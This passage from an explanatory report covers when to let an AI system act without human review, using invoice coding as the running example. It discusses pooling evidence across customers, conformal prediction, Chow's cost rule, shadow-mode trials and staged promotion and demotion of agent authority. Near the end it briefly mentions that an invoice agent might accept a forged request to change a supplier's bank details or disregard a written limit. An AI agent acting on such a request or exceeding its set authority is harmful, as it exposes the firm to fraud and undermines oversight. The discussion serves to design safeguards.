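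Without local examples, general knowledge can fall well short. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), a simple word-frequency classifier routed 88% of 200 IT tickets correctly, while GPT-4.1 with a written prompt routed 36% to 41% correctly. Ceccherini and colleagues gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, the accountancy firm's definitions of its categories but no past invoices. Its F1, averaged over categories, was 0.55 lower than that of their best trained model. They had ruled out larger models hosted by another company because the invoices were confidential. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and Qwen3-4B is small, so newer models may well do better, but no model can infer from general knowledge which of two sensible codes a particular firm prefers.

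### Borrowing evidence of safety

Even the strictest supplier can use a model trained on earlier customers' cases, because it can test that model on the new customer's own cases. The dispute is over whether earlier customers' error records can also count in that test as evidence about the new customer's error rate.

Statisticians who count them use partial pooling, which places the new customer's estimate between its own record and the average of the others. The usual formula assumes that customers' true error rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

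estimate = (n₀ × m + e) / (n₀ + n).

Here m is the other customers' average error rate at the same threshold, and e is the number of errors among the n reviewed cases that the new customer's threshold would accept. The prior has the same weight as n₀ of the new customer's own cases.

This approach is attractive because it is fast. Suppose earlier customers suggest an error rate of 1% and the prior carries as much weight as 200 cases. The supplier can be 91% sure that the error rate for the invoice customer is within the 2% budget before that customer has sent anything. The strict supplier needed almost five months to reach its required 90% confidence from local cases alone, and most of that wait was unnecessary if the prior is right.

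Suppose the first 50 reviewed cases contain four errors. With a prior worth 200 cases, the estimated error rate is (2 + 4) / 250, or 2.4%. With a prior worth 20, it is (0.2 + 4) / 70, or 6%. The raw rate is 8%. All three figures come from the same invoices and differ only because of the supplier's choice of n₀.

| What the prior is worth | Share of customers it implies have a true error rate above 8% | Estimate after 4 errors in 50 | Chance that a customer with a true rate of 8% seems to meet the 2% budget after 50 cases |
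|---|---|---|---|
| 200 cases | About one in a million | 2.4% | 43% |
| 20 cases | About one in 46 | 6% | 8% |
| Nothing (raw rate) | No assumption | 8% | 8% |

The second column shows why a strong prior hides an unusual customer. A prior worth 200 cases assumes that almost no customers have an 8% error rate, so the formula attributes such a customer's errors to chance. The last column shows the consequence for a supplier who relies on the estimate alone. With the strong prior, a customer can have three errors in 50 cases and still get an estimated error rate of 2%.

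Two checks reduce the danger. First, a supplier can require 90% confidence that the error rate is within the budget, instead of relying on the estimate alone. Under the strong prior, a single error in the first 50 cases then lowers confidence to about 88% and halts automation. Second, the supplier can check how likely the result would be under the prior. If the strong prior were right, only about one new customer in 160 would have four or more errors in 50 cases, compared with one in 26 under the weak prior. A supplier who sees that many errors should therefore question the prior before attributing them to chance.

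### Borrowing a cut-off

A second way to borrow evidence starts from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The set is meant to contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. The method scores how badly each possible answer fits the case and keeps those that score at or below a cut-off, which is set using the scores of correct answers in reviewed cases.

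With few reviewed cases, the sets become useless. If there are 16, the method ranks their scores together with a seventeenth score of infinity, which stands in for the new case. To reach 95%, it has to use that infinite score as the cut-off, so it keeps every possible answer.

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, learn the cut-off from other tasks. For a supplier, each earlier customer would be one task. The method has three steps:

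1. On some of the earlier tasks, train a scoring model, along with a second model that looks at a few reviewed cases and predicts the cut-off that a large sample would give.
2. On the remaining earlier tasks, compare the predicted cut-offs with plentiful reviewed cases. Find the smallest correction that makes the sets contain the correct answer often enough on average.
3. For the new task, predict a cut-off from its few reviewed cases and add the correction.

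Fisch and colleagues tried this on images of ten kinds of object and on sentences expressing ten kinds of relationship, with 16 examples of each kind. At a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction returned all ten answers every time. Their method met the target on both tasks and returned an average of 3.8 answers for images and 1.65 for sentences.

Letting the system act whenever the set contains a single answer would not by itself keep selective risk at 5%. The 5% target applies to all cases, and the misses could all fall among those the system handles. At 60% coverage, as many as 8.3% of the automated cases could be wrong.

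The guarantee also holds only on average across tasks, so one customer's error rate could still far exceed the target. Fisch and colleagues prove that their method approaches the target for each task as its reviewed cases accumulate, but they acknowledge that ordinary conformal prediction also becomes usable by then.

### How many earlier customers are enough

Later work shows that the number of earlier customers can matter more than the number of cases. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends conformal prediction to data that come in groups, such as pupils in schools. In its version for a new group, every earlier group gets an equal share of the weight, however many cases it holds. The new group gets the same share, placed at infinity because its scores are unknown. With ten earlier groups, that share is one in 11, or 9%. A 95% coverage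 target allows at most 5% of the weight at infinity, so the method can't rule out any answer, even if each earlier group has a million cases.

For a 98% target, which matches the invoice customer's 2% budget, the new customer's share can be at most one in 50. The supplier therefore needs at least 49 earlier customers for calibration, besides those it used to train the model. The correction that Fisch and colleagues use has the same limit. A young supplier with a dozen large customers can't use this kind of evidence.

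Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, ease the limit by adding a few cases from the new group. Their method needs each group's full size to weight its cases, but the new group is still growing, so they pick an earlier group at random, use its size for the new group, and drop the earlier group from calibration. Half of the new group's cases then adjust the predictions to that group, and the other half help set the cut-off.

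They tested the method on the incomes of recent immigrants in California. In each of 1,000 trials, they drew 20 areas as earlier groups and one as the new group. With data from the earlier areas alone, the average prediction interval was about $531,000 wide. Adding five local cases narrowed it to $316,000, and adding 20 narrowed it to $175,000, 67% less than with no local data. Without the other areas, 20 local cases gave an average width of $211,000, and fewer than 20 gave infinitely wide intervals. The target was for the intervals to contain the true income in 90% of trials, and they did so in at least 93.8% throughout.

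The experiment involved predicting a number rather than an account code, and the guarantee still holds only on average across groups. The guarantee also assumes that a group's size is unrelated to how its cases behave. Customers may well violate this assumption, since a large company is likely to have more complicated books than a small one. The guarantee then no longer applies, though Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations need not matter much in practice.

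No method can remove the averaging altogether. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual, and not just on average, is impossible without assumptions about the data. *Conditional Predictive Inference for General Structured Data with Group Symmetries* (2026) notes that later work found similar obstacles even for weaker guarantees. The supplier can avoid the problem for a customer with enough reviewed cases by testing that customer as a population of its own. For a new customer, the supplier has to assume something about how that customer resembles the others.

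### When customers differ or cannot share

The main objection to borrowed evidence is that the new customer may not resemble the others. One reply is to estimate how much customers differ and let that decide the strength of the prior. If v is the variance of true error rates between customers, then

n₀ = m(1 − m) / v − 1.

With an average of 1%, a typical spread of 0.7 percentage points gives the prior the weight of about 200 cases, and a spread of 2.2 points gives it the weight of about 20. The choice between the two priors in the table therefore depends on how much earlier customers differed from one another.

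The spread in true error rates is hard to estimate from only a few customers. If the supplier has 50 reviewed cases from each customer, the observed error rates will vary by about 1.4 percentage points through luck alone, even if every true rate is 1%. The supplier has to subtract this noise to estimate the real spread. Winn faced a similar problem with five users and warned that, with so few, the initial assumption about spread would strongly influence the model. A cautious supplier should start by assuming a wide spread and narrow it only as more customers join.

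Another response is to pool only similar customers. This makes sense for predictions, where even a few words on the type of business helped the models of Ceccherini and colleagues. But it can quickly leave too few customers to provide evidence of safety. A supplier with 300 customers might have only 20 restaurants among them, well below the 49 customers that a 98% target requires. Pooling all 300 would provide enough customers but bring back the doubt about whether a restaurant resembles a builder.

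Customers may also refuse to share data, or have no right to share it. Suppliers handle this in different ways. Zendesk removes names, email addresses and other identifying details before it trains models that other customers will use. Slack's *Privacy Principles* describe a global recommendation model that never receives customers' messages, only numerical scores that outside models compute from them. MuleSoft, which makes integration software, doesn't train models on what customers submit to its AI features, and doesn't share those submissions between customers. A supplier with that policy has to rely on pretrained models and the customer's own cases.

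Partial pooling of error rates requires customers to share much less data. For each threshold, a customer shares only the number of cases reviewed and the number of errors found, not the invoices themselves. Many customers who would never share their ledgers might agree to share these counts. Pooling would not help the hospital whose contract counts only its own failures.

### Borrow the model and certify it locally

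The remaining reply is to use other customers' data to plan the final test, but not as evidence in it. The running bet from the strict view allows this because its guarantee holds for any bet the supplier fixes before seeing the answer. Other customers' records can suggest how much to bet. They can also suggest which threshold to test, so the supplier doesn't have to divide the permitted error among all 15 thresholds.

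For the invoice customer, testing one threshold chosen in advance, with the best possible bet, reduces the number of accepted invoices needed for certification at 30% coverage from about 700 to about 280, and the time from almost five months to less than two. If a borrowed model could also handle 60% of invoices at the same 0.5% error rate, certification would take less than a month.

These figures assume that the other customers are a good guide. If they are not, a threshold that is unsafe for this customer still has at most a 10% chance of passing. If the threshold is safe but the bet is badly sized, the customer waits longer. A supplier who may want to test a second threshold must reserve part of the 10% for it from the start, which makes the first test slower.

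## Widen early and weigh errors against the cost of review

The invoice customer needed almost five months to certify a threshold from its own cases, or just under two with the help of other customers' records. Supporters of early automation argue that this wait costs money. Suppose a review costs $2 (three minutes at $40 an hour) and an uncorrected wrong code costs $50. During the longer wait, people review about 700 invoices that the model could have coded at the 30% threshold. Those reviews cost $1,400, and the model would have miscoded three or four of the invoices, so the customer pays about $400 to prevent each $50 error.

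A fixed error budget can waste money too, because a 2% limit is the same whether a wrong code costs $5 or $5,000.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for rejecting doubtful cases in pattern recognition. Let p be the probability that the model's answer to a case is wrong, E the cost of an uncorrected error and R the cost of a review. Acting costs p × E on average, and abstaining costs R. The system should therefore act when

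p × E < R, or p < R / E.

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, the system should act on an invoice without review when the chance of a wrong code is below 4%. If an error costs $10, the limit is 20%.

Because p refers to a single case, the limit applies to the error rate on the invoices that wider coverage would add.

| Coverage | Error rate on the added invoices | Monthly cost if an error costs $50 | Monthly cost if an error costs $10 |
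|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None added | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 30% | 0.5% | $738 | $708 |
| 60% | 3.5% | $700 | $460 |
| 80% | 18% | $1,400 | $440 |
| 100% | 51% | $3,750 | $750 |

If each error costs $50, the customer should stop widening automation at 60%, because the next 100 invoices have an error rate of 18%. If each error costs $10, the customer should continue to 80%. The error rates are averages over each band, so a finer table might put the best stopping point within a band.

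The customer needs only a rough estimate of what an error costs. Of the five levels in the table, 60% is the cheapest for any error cost between about $11 and $57, and full abstention is the cheapest only above $400. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses dollar costs to choose between language models and recommends repeating the calculation over a range of prices, since the best choice often stays the same.

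The supplier doesn't need to know p exactly either. If it thinks the error rate at the 30% threshold is equally likely to be 0.5% or 7%, the average is 3.75%, which is below the 4% limit, so acting is still slightly cheaper than reviewing. Reviewers' mistakes delay certification, but they also strengthen the case for acting. If reviewers miscode 1% of invoices, a review costs $2 plus 1% of $50, or $2.50, and the limit on p rises from 4% to 5%.

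The disagreement with the strict view is narrower than it looks. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that minimising cost and maximising coverage within an error budget lead to the same kind of rule, which is to act when a case's expected error is below a cut-off. Every error budget therefore implies a dollar cost per error. By choosing a 2% budget, the invoice customer behaves as if a wrong code costs between $11 and $57. If its errors really cost $10, the budget is too tight, but the customer loses only $20 a month as a result, far less than it would lose by waiting for proof.

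### Mistakes that are easy to undo

How much harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone can reverse it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) tested a spam filter on one person's mail, with 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones. They counted blocking a legitimate message as 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through if the filter deletes blocked mail, but nine times as bad if it returns the message and asks the sender to write to a private address.

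When the filter deleted the messages it blocked, even its best version did more than six times as much total harm as having no filter. Nearly 99% of the blocked messages were spam, but about three lost legitimate messages outweighed more than 200 blocked spam messages. When the filter returned blocked messages instead, it cut the total harm to about a third of the level with no filter. It also beat having no filter when trained on very little mail (the smallest training sets held about 100 messages). This supports automating reversible actions early, though the evidence comes from one mailbox, and the researchers chose the filter's best settings using the same messages they tested it on.

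For invoices too, the best level of coverage can depend on how easily errors can be reversed. Suppose the customer's accountant already checks the ledger each month, finds nine in ten wrong codes and fixes each for $5. The average wrong code then costs $9.50 instead of $50, so the limit on p rises to 21% and 80% coverage becomes the cheapest level. The check has to happen before the codes go into a tax return, because errors are harder to undo after that.

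### The cost of learning when to act

Chow's rule needs an estimate of p, which the supplier has to learn. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, measure how much a system loses while it learns. They give it a list of experts, each of which combines a predictor with a rule for abstaining. For every case, the system follows one expert. It pays 1 for a wrong answer, nothing for a right one and a fixed cost c for abstaining. Its regret is

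regret = expected total cost of the system − expected total cost of the best single expert.

This measure counts too much abstention as a loss. For the invoice customer, c is $2 / $50, or 0.04. If the 60% threshold is the best expert on the list, a system that abstains on everything adds $300 of regret every month.

For one of their algorithms, Cortes and colleagues prove that regret after T cases with K experts is at most

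√(2(c² + 1) × T × ln K),

even if an adversary chooses the cases. The bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero. It says little about a cold start, however. With 15 candidate thresholds, the bound after the first 500 invoices is equal to the cost of 52 errors, while reviewing all 500 would cost as much as 20. The bound doesn't fall below the cost of reviewing everything until about 3,400 invoices, or nearly seven months. (The proof covers problems with two possible answers, so this assumes that the bound carries over to 40 account codes.) Actual regret may be much lower, but the theorem can't reassure a customer in its first few months.

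In this model the system sees the correct answer only when it acts, whereas with the invoice customer it sees the answer when it abstains. Cortes and colleagues show that a system that learns only by acting can get stuck abstaining. Suppose a cautious expert and a bold expert both act on the common cases, and the cautious one makes slightly fewer errors there. Only the bold expert acts on the remaining cases, and it does well enough on them to be better overall. A system that sees the common cases first will come to prefer the cautious expert. It will then abstain on the remaining cases and never get the results that would show the bold expert is better.

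The proposed remedy, an algorithm called UCB-GT, sometimes counts an unseen answer as correct. To limit the distortion, it does this only for experts that rarely act when the chosen expert abstains. On ten datasets, with 2,000 experts and 10,000 cases each, UCB-GT had lower regret than two simpler methods, and on most of them it came close to a system that saw every correct answer. Abstention costs in the main experiments ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, so errors cost much less relative to reviews than they do for the invoice customer.

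### Exploring on purpose

Some systems have to act in order to learn. A marketing system can't find out whether someone would click on an offer without showing it. According to *Personalized optimization model*, a documentation page for Adobe's marketing software, the software shows offers at random until it has trained its first model. Afterwards it still shows random offers in at least 10% of traffic, and it sends another 5% to a component that makes optimistic assumptions about new offers.

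An offer with fewer than 250 displays in the last 30 days, or with no clicks or other successes, stays eligible for this exploration traffic. In personalised traffic, the software ranks it level with the worst-scoring offer until the new offer has enough data and the model has gone through its weekly retraining. A new offer therefore ranks low for lack of evidence but can still be shown. Adobe's *Decisioning frequently asked questions* recommends 1,000 displays per offer each week and warns that 250 in 30 days, the minimum for training, may not give the best performance.

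A customer-support system could use a similar policy. It would normally pass questions on unfamiliar topics to a person, but answer a small random share of them to see whether its answers solve the problem. Exploration is less useful for the invoice customer, because shadow mode gives the supplier the same information without the errors. If an error costs $50, letting the system act on an invoice between 60% and 80% coverage would cost an average of $7 more than a review.

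### When the model's confidence is wrong

Early automation is riskiest when the model's probabilities are unreliable, as they often are during a cold start. Suppose the model reports 97% confidence on a group of invoices but codes only 90% of them correctly. The supplier expects automatic coding to cost $1.50 an invoice, less than a review, but the actual cost is $5. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the cut-off a case is on. Miscalibration far from the cut-off is therefore harmless, but with a cut-off at 96% confidence, a few points of overconfidence can put a case on the wrong side.

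In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that a single threshold may not give the best balance of errors and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors. They propose a separate threshold for each class. On farmland images with five classes, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same rate of abstention. But they set the thresholds on the test data, which favours the method with more thresholds. A new customer with 40 account codes would also have too few reviewed cases to set 40 thresholds.

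A simpler safeguard is to use a cautious estimate of the error rate instead of the model's stated confidence. After a month of shadow mode, the supplier has about 150 reviewed invoices above the 30% threshold. The supplier can be 90% confident that the error rate is below the 4% limit if the model miscoded no more than two of these invoices, provided the supplier chose the threshold beforehand and kept the invoices out of training. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has a 96% chance of passing this test. If it passes, the system could start after one month, whereas the fastest certification at 2% takes almost two.

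The same check would usually fail for the invoices between 30% and 60% coverage, because their 3.5% error rate is so close to the limit. But failing it would cost the customer only $38 a month, since acting on those invoices is barely cheaper than reviewing them. Proof takes longest to collect when the two options cost nearly the same, which is also when a supplier loses little by staying cautious.

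### Rare disasters and other people's losses

A cautious estimate of the error rate doesn't help if the supplier has the wrong cost for an error. Suppose the supplier estimates that a wrong code costs $50, but one in 200 leads to a $20,000 tax bill. The average wrong code then costs about $150, and the cheapest coverage is 30%. At 60% coverage, the system would make about 72 errors in its first year. There is a 70% chance that none of them would lead to such a bill, in which case the supplier would see no reason to change its estimate.

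One answer is to set a separate limit for severe errors, which works only if the supplier can recognise in advance the invoices that might cause them. If all severe errors come from 25 tax invoices a month, people can review all 25 for at most an extra $50. The system can then run at 60% coverage for no more than $750 a month in total, compared with about $812 if the supplier keeps coverage at 30% for all invoices.

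Some losses cannot be reversed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that most regret guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. Average regret can approach zero while a system keeps making serious mistakes. They instead multiply together each case's chance of avoiding irreparable harm. If that chance is 99.9% per case, the chance of avoiding such harm across 1,000 cases is 37%.

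*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies a system that can ask a mentor for help, and assumes that an action the mentor takes in one case is probably safe in similar ones. The paper proves that, even with this assumption, a system whose rate of asking falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The system can avoid this if the mentor also follows a rule of a learnable kind. It then acts when a situation is close to ones it has asked about and otherwise asks again. A supplier could treat payments this way, with a person approving any transfer to an unfamiliar bank account.

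The costs may also leave out people who have no say in setting them. Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered counting a wrongly returned email as no worse than a missed spam message, but only if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as what the organisation using the model would pay to avoid it. For a medical diagnosis, they multiply a malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to one, about 1 in 1,500, and get $333. This figure leaves out harm to patients who never sue. If a doctor's review cost $20, Chow's rule would allow automatic diagnoses with up to a 6% chance of error, but the limit would fall to 0.4% if each error did patients an average of $5,000 of harm.

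An error budget set by the people at risk, or by a contract that protects them, can correct for this, since the supplier would minimise costs only within that limit. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) studies such a compromise, in which a system must keep its cumulative error rate under a fixed cap with high probability while asking people for as few labels as possible.

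## Grant authority in stages, one task at a time, by a person's decision

Someone has to choose the error budget and estimate how much harm an error does. A fourth view is that a person should also approve or reject each expansion of automation, using the statistics as evidence.

The main argument for this view is that a person can know things the reviewed cases do not contain. Suppose the invoice customer's 30% threshold has passed every test, but the customer's finance manager knows that the company will adopt a new chart of accounts in three weeks. The manager would be right to wait, because the test results apply to the old chart and more testing on past invoices would not reveal the coming change.

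Military buyers have long combined a numerical test with a judgement of this kind. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) allowed lighter inspection, with smaller samples, after ten lots in a row had passed with few defects in total, provided that production was steady and lighter inspection was "considered desirable". For the assembly of ration packs, the Defense Logistics Agency leaves that choice solely to the military inspector in charge, who weighs the contractor's record. The inspector works for the buyer, and the invoice customer's finance manager is likewise a better person to decide than the system's supplier, which may earn more as coverage grows.

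### From watching to acting alone

Most schemes have similar stages, which for invoices would look like this.

| Stage | What the system does | What a person does | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Predicts a code that reviewers don't see | Codes every invoice | 0% |
| Draft | Suggests a code | Chooses and enters the code | 0% |
| Act after approval | Prepares the entry and posts it once a person agrees | Approves or corrects every entry | 0% |
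| Act alone | Posts entries above the threshold and passes on the rest | Handles exceptions and an audit sample | Above 0% |

The names and divisions of the stages vary. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), who work for the vendor Brightbeam AI, use three modes called shadow, trial and production in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds a level at which an agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering) may pass some of its authority to other agents. In *The Integrator Advantage*, a position paper without a field test, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) advise small firms to let an agent handle standard cases alone only after its results have been stable.

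Coverage stays at zero until the last stage, but the approval stage can still save a lot of work. Suppose coding an invoice from scratch takes three minutes, approving a suggested code takes one, and correcting each of the 75 wrong suggestions takes another three. The customer's monthly workload then falls from 25 hours to about 12. If the system acts alone on 60% of invoices and a person reviews the rest, the workload falls to about 7 hours.

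Cheaper review also lowers the error threshold in Chow's rule. At $40 an hour, a one-minute approval costs about $0.67, so the system should act alone only when the chance of error is below about 1.4%, compared with 4% before. The invoices between 30% and 60% coverage have an error rate of 3.5%, so they should stay at the approval stage. This assumes that the person really checks the code in that minute.

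Medical training uses more stages between approval and independence. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a scale for trainee radiation technologists in Taiwan. A supervisor first checks all of a trainee's items, then only the key items, and finally the key items only if needed. A software supplier could similarly audit half of the automated invoices at first and a tenth later.

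### What shadow mode reveals

Shadow mode tests the model together with everything that feeds it data. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tried it in *The silent trial* with a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-out images from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random kidney that needed surgery above a random one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 523 kidneys from new patients, the AUROC fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney for surgery. The treating doctors couldn't see these predictions, so the failure didn't affect anyone's care.

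The main problem was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.91 on another 711 kidneys. An invoice model could fail in the same way if it was trained on emailed PDFs and the new customer sends photographs of paper receipts.

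Smaller drops also occur. *DEPLOYR* reports on 12 models for laboratory tests whose AUROC was generally several percentage points lower on live cases than on old records, possibly because some data in the hospital's archive were not available at the moment of prediction. It recommends basing the final launch decision on figures from shadow mode. In *From prediction to practice*, a model that predicted missed MRI appointments fell from 0.65 to 0.61 over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, partly because the mix of appointments had changed.

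Shadow mode can also expose mistakes in the existing process. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness, 22 of whom used homelessness services over the next year. Acting on the list would have brought early help to 17 people whom the existing process missed. When the invoice model disagrees with a person, the mistake may likewise be the person's, so someone needs to check the disagreements before counting them as model errors.

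A quiet period in shadow mode doesn't show that a program would catch a real fault. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a program that checks an AI agent's output raised a false alarm on its first live run because about ten sources all repeated the same star-rating field. The developers fixed the problem that day, and the program then ran for 26 days without raising an alarm, which is good evidence only that the false alarms had stopped.

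Shadow mode also cannot show what happens after an action, such as a supplier disputing a payment. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) therefore recommends that the system next act only on low-risk tasks, under hard cost limits, and then be compared with the old process in a randomised test.

### Why scope belongs to a task

A system can be ready for one task but not another. Medical schools treat students this way. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* gives the example of a student who can be trusted to take a patient's history in one situation but needs close supervision in another, and argues that the same reasoning should apply to AI.

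An average error rate can hide such differences. Suppose the system codes 300 invoices a month at 60% coverage. Of these, 240 are regular bills with one error among them, and 60 are equipment purchases with five. The average meets the 2% budget, but the error rate is 0.4% for regular bills and 8.3% for equipment purchases. The finance manager can let the system code regular bills on its own and keep equipment purchases at the approval stage, which gives 48% coverage with a selective risk of 0.4%. Raising a single threshold might not achieve this, since the model may be just as confident about equipment as about regular bills.

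Tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software team that lets an agent install minor updates to third-party code on its own, because automatic tests can catch most problems. For any change to the login system, the team requires a plan that a person has approved. The team records these levels of authority as explicit decisions and revises them as results come in.

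Splitting the work too finely creates another problem, because each task needs its own reviewed cases. The invoice customer would probably do better with five or six tasks than with one for each of its 40 account codes.

### The Digital Apprentice's promotion formula

Weber and Taneja (2026), who work for the vendor Pheo, formalise staged authority in *The Digital Apprentice*. Each skill starts in a tier where the system only observes, and it moves to drafting once a person authorises this. In the third tier, a person approves each output before it takes effect, and in the fourth, the system acts alone.

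For each promotion after the first, the system groups its outputs on that skill into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates the correction rate:

ρ = (outputs that a person had to correct) / N.

A skill can move up a tier only if it meets these conditions:

- ρ is lower in the current window than it was three windows earlier;
- ρ is at or below a fixed ceiling;
- if a validated quality scorer is available, enough of the outputs in the window reach its minimum score;
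- a person has recorded an authorisation.

The requirement for a falling correction rate has a strange effect. Suppose each window contains 100 invoices and the ceiling is 5%.

| Task | Corrections in windows 1 to 4 | Lower than three windows earlier? | Within the ceiling? | May the manager promote it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel costs | 12, 9, 6, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software subscriptions | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | Yes | No |
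| Office rent | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No | Yes | No |

The formula allows promotion only for the task with the most corrections. A task that needs no corrections from the start can never qualify, because its rate cannot fall below zero. If the model miscoded one rent invoice in window 5 and none in window 8, rent would then qualify because of that mistake. A task with a constant true correction rate of 2% would also pass this condition by chance in about 40% of windows.

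A falling rate shows that the system is improving, but the number of wrong codes in the ledger depends on how high the rate is. A better formula would keep the ceiling and require only that the rate has not clearly risen. The customer would still have to choose the ceiling and the window size, since Weber and Taneja give no values for either.

The system automatically demotes a skill if its correction rate exceeds a set limit or if new inputs differ too much from earlier ones. A person must authorise the skill again before it can return. However, one-sided feedback can make the correction rate fall once the system acts alone, so automatic demotion works only if people also audit a sample of the system's decisions.

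Weber and Taneja's pilot measured output quality on 40 to 60 prompts per condition. One language model wrote the answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system had organised the professional's material into guidance on method and style. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. The pilot did not test promotion, so the results don't show whether the formula promotes the right skills or whether demotion comes in time.

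### After a task meets its target

GitLab, which sells software-development tools, recommends in its playbook (2026) setting an explicit accuracy or success rate that an agent must reach before it gains more autonomy. Once the agent reaches that rate, reviewers should regularly ask why its autonomy hasn't widened. Anyone who wants to keep the task at its current level of autonomy then has to give a reason, whereas Weber and Taneja keep it there until someone authorises a change.

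GitLab's approach keeps a safe task from staying under review just because nobody reconsidered it. It could also pressure a manager whose reasons for caution are hard to quantify. GitLab has a commercial interest in wider use of its agents. The playbook's main example is a company that gradually expanded AI code review after a poor start, but it contains no error rates.

CHAP is a protocol for recording work that people and agents share, and it lets people decide how much risk is acceptable. Shahid and colleagues give an example of a promotion check that requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents and no policy breaches. The rates at which people change or reject the agent's work must stay within limits set by the operator, the abstention rate must fall in an expected range, and people in designated roles must sign off. The abstention range is a sensible addition because a sudden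 drop in abstentions may mean the model has become overconfident.

CHAP can also record whether a reviewer refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Weber and Taneja's formula would count both tidying an invoice's description and changing its account code as corrections, though only the changed code counts against the error budget. CHAP is still a draft, and the tests Shahid and colleagues describe check whether software follows the protocol, not whether people make good promotion decisions with it.

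### Why demotion should be faster

Under the 1989 military standard, a supplier needed ten accepted lots to reach lighter inspection and lost it after a single rejected lot. The international standard ISO 2859-1 similarly requires a score of at least 30 for lighter inspection and ends it when one batch fails, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. A later military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, makes lighter inspection optional when the conditions hold ("may") but requires a return to normal inspection after a failure ("shall").

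The costs for the invoice customer justify the same asymmetry. At the 30% threshold, the system codes 150 invoices a month on its own. If it is still performing well, sending those invoices back to the approval stage costs the customer about $60 a month more than the errors it prevents. If drift has raised the error rate to 10%, letting the system continue on its own costs about $620 a month more than approval would. Demotion also brings back the reviewers' answers, so the manager soon learns whether it was necessary.

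A demotion rule can still be too sensitive. Suppose the manager audits 30 automated invoices a month and demotes the task after any error. At a true error rate of 0.5%, this would happen by chance in 14% of months, which is tolerable because an unnecessary demotion does little harm. At 2%, it would happen in 45% of months, and the task would keep moving back and forth between stages. For this reason, Weber and Taneja base their trigger on a rate rather than a single error.

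Some events should prompt demotion or a new test before any error appears. *Soei* (2026) proposes autonomy levels for coding agents. The system replays old test cases and automatically demotes an agent if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that permission can lapse when an agent's model, memory or tools change, because the user approved an earlier version. Planning for reductions in authority appears to be uncommon. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, the product and technology chief of Basware, an invoice-software vendor, writes that almost every deployment plan he sees describes how authority expands, but very few describe how it is reduced.

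### What a threshold cannot settle

A confidence threshold treats all mistakes alike unless someone specifies which are worse, and it can't be held responsible for them. If the finance manager signs off on automating regular bills, the customer's auditors know whom to ask, and the manager has a reason to find out what might go wrong.

A person can also rule out an action, however good the model's record is. Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed ceiling on what an agent may do. An agent can earn more authority below the ceiling by performing well, but good performance cannot raise the ceiling. One reason is that success on ordinary cases is poor evidence that a system will resist an attack. A system that has coded thousands of genuine invoices correctly may still accept a forged request to change a supplier's bank details.

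The Basware executive gives the same example, arguing that an invoice agent may need to read a supplier's record but should not be able to change the bank details in it. He wants the finance system to enforce that limit, since an agent may not follow a written instruction. GitLab has designed settings of this kind for its own agents, so that an administrator can allow a tool every time, require approval for each use, or block it. Koch and Wellbrock also advise small firms not to start with high-value payments, legal commitments, or decisions about hiring and pay.

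### When sign-off becomes a formality or a delay

A busy manager may sign whatever the system recommends. The Basware executive describes this happening with individual cases, where people who face a few hundred recommendations by lunchtime click through them. CHAP can prove that someone approved a decision, but Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it can't stop a person from approving without reading.

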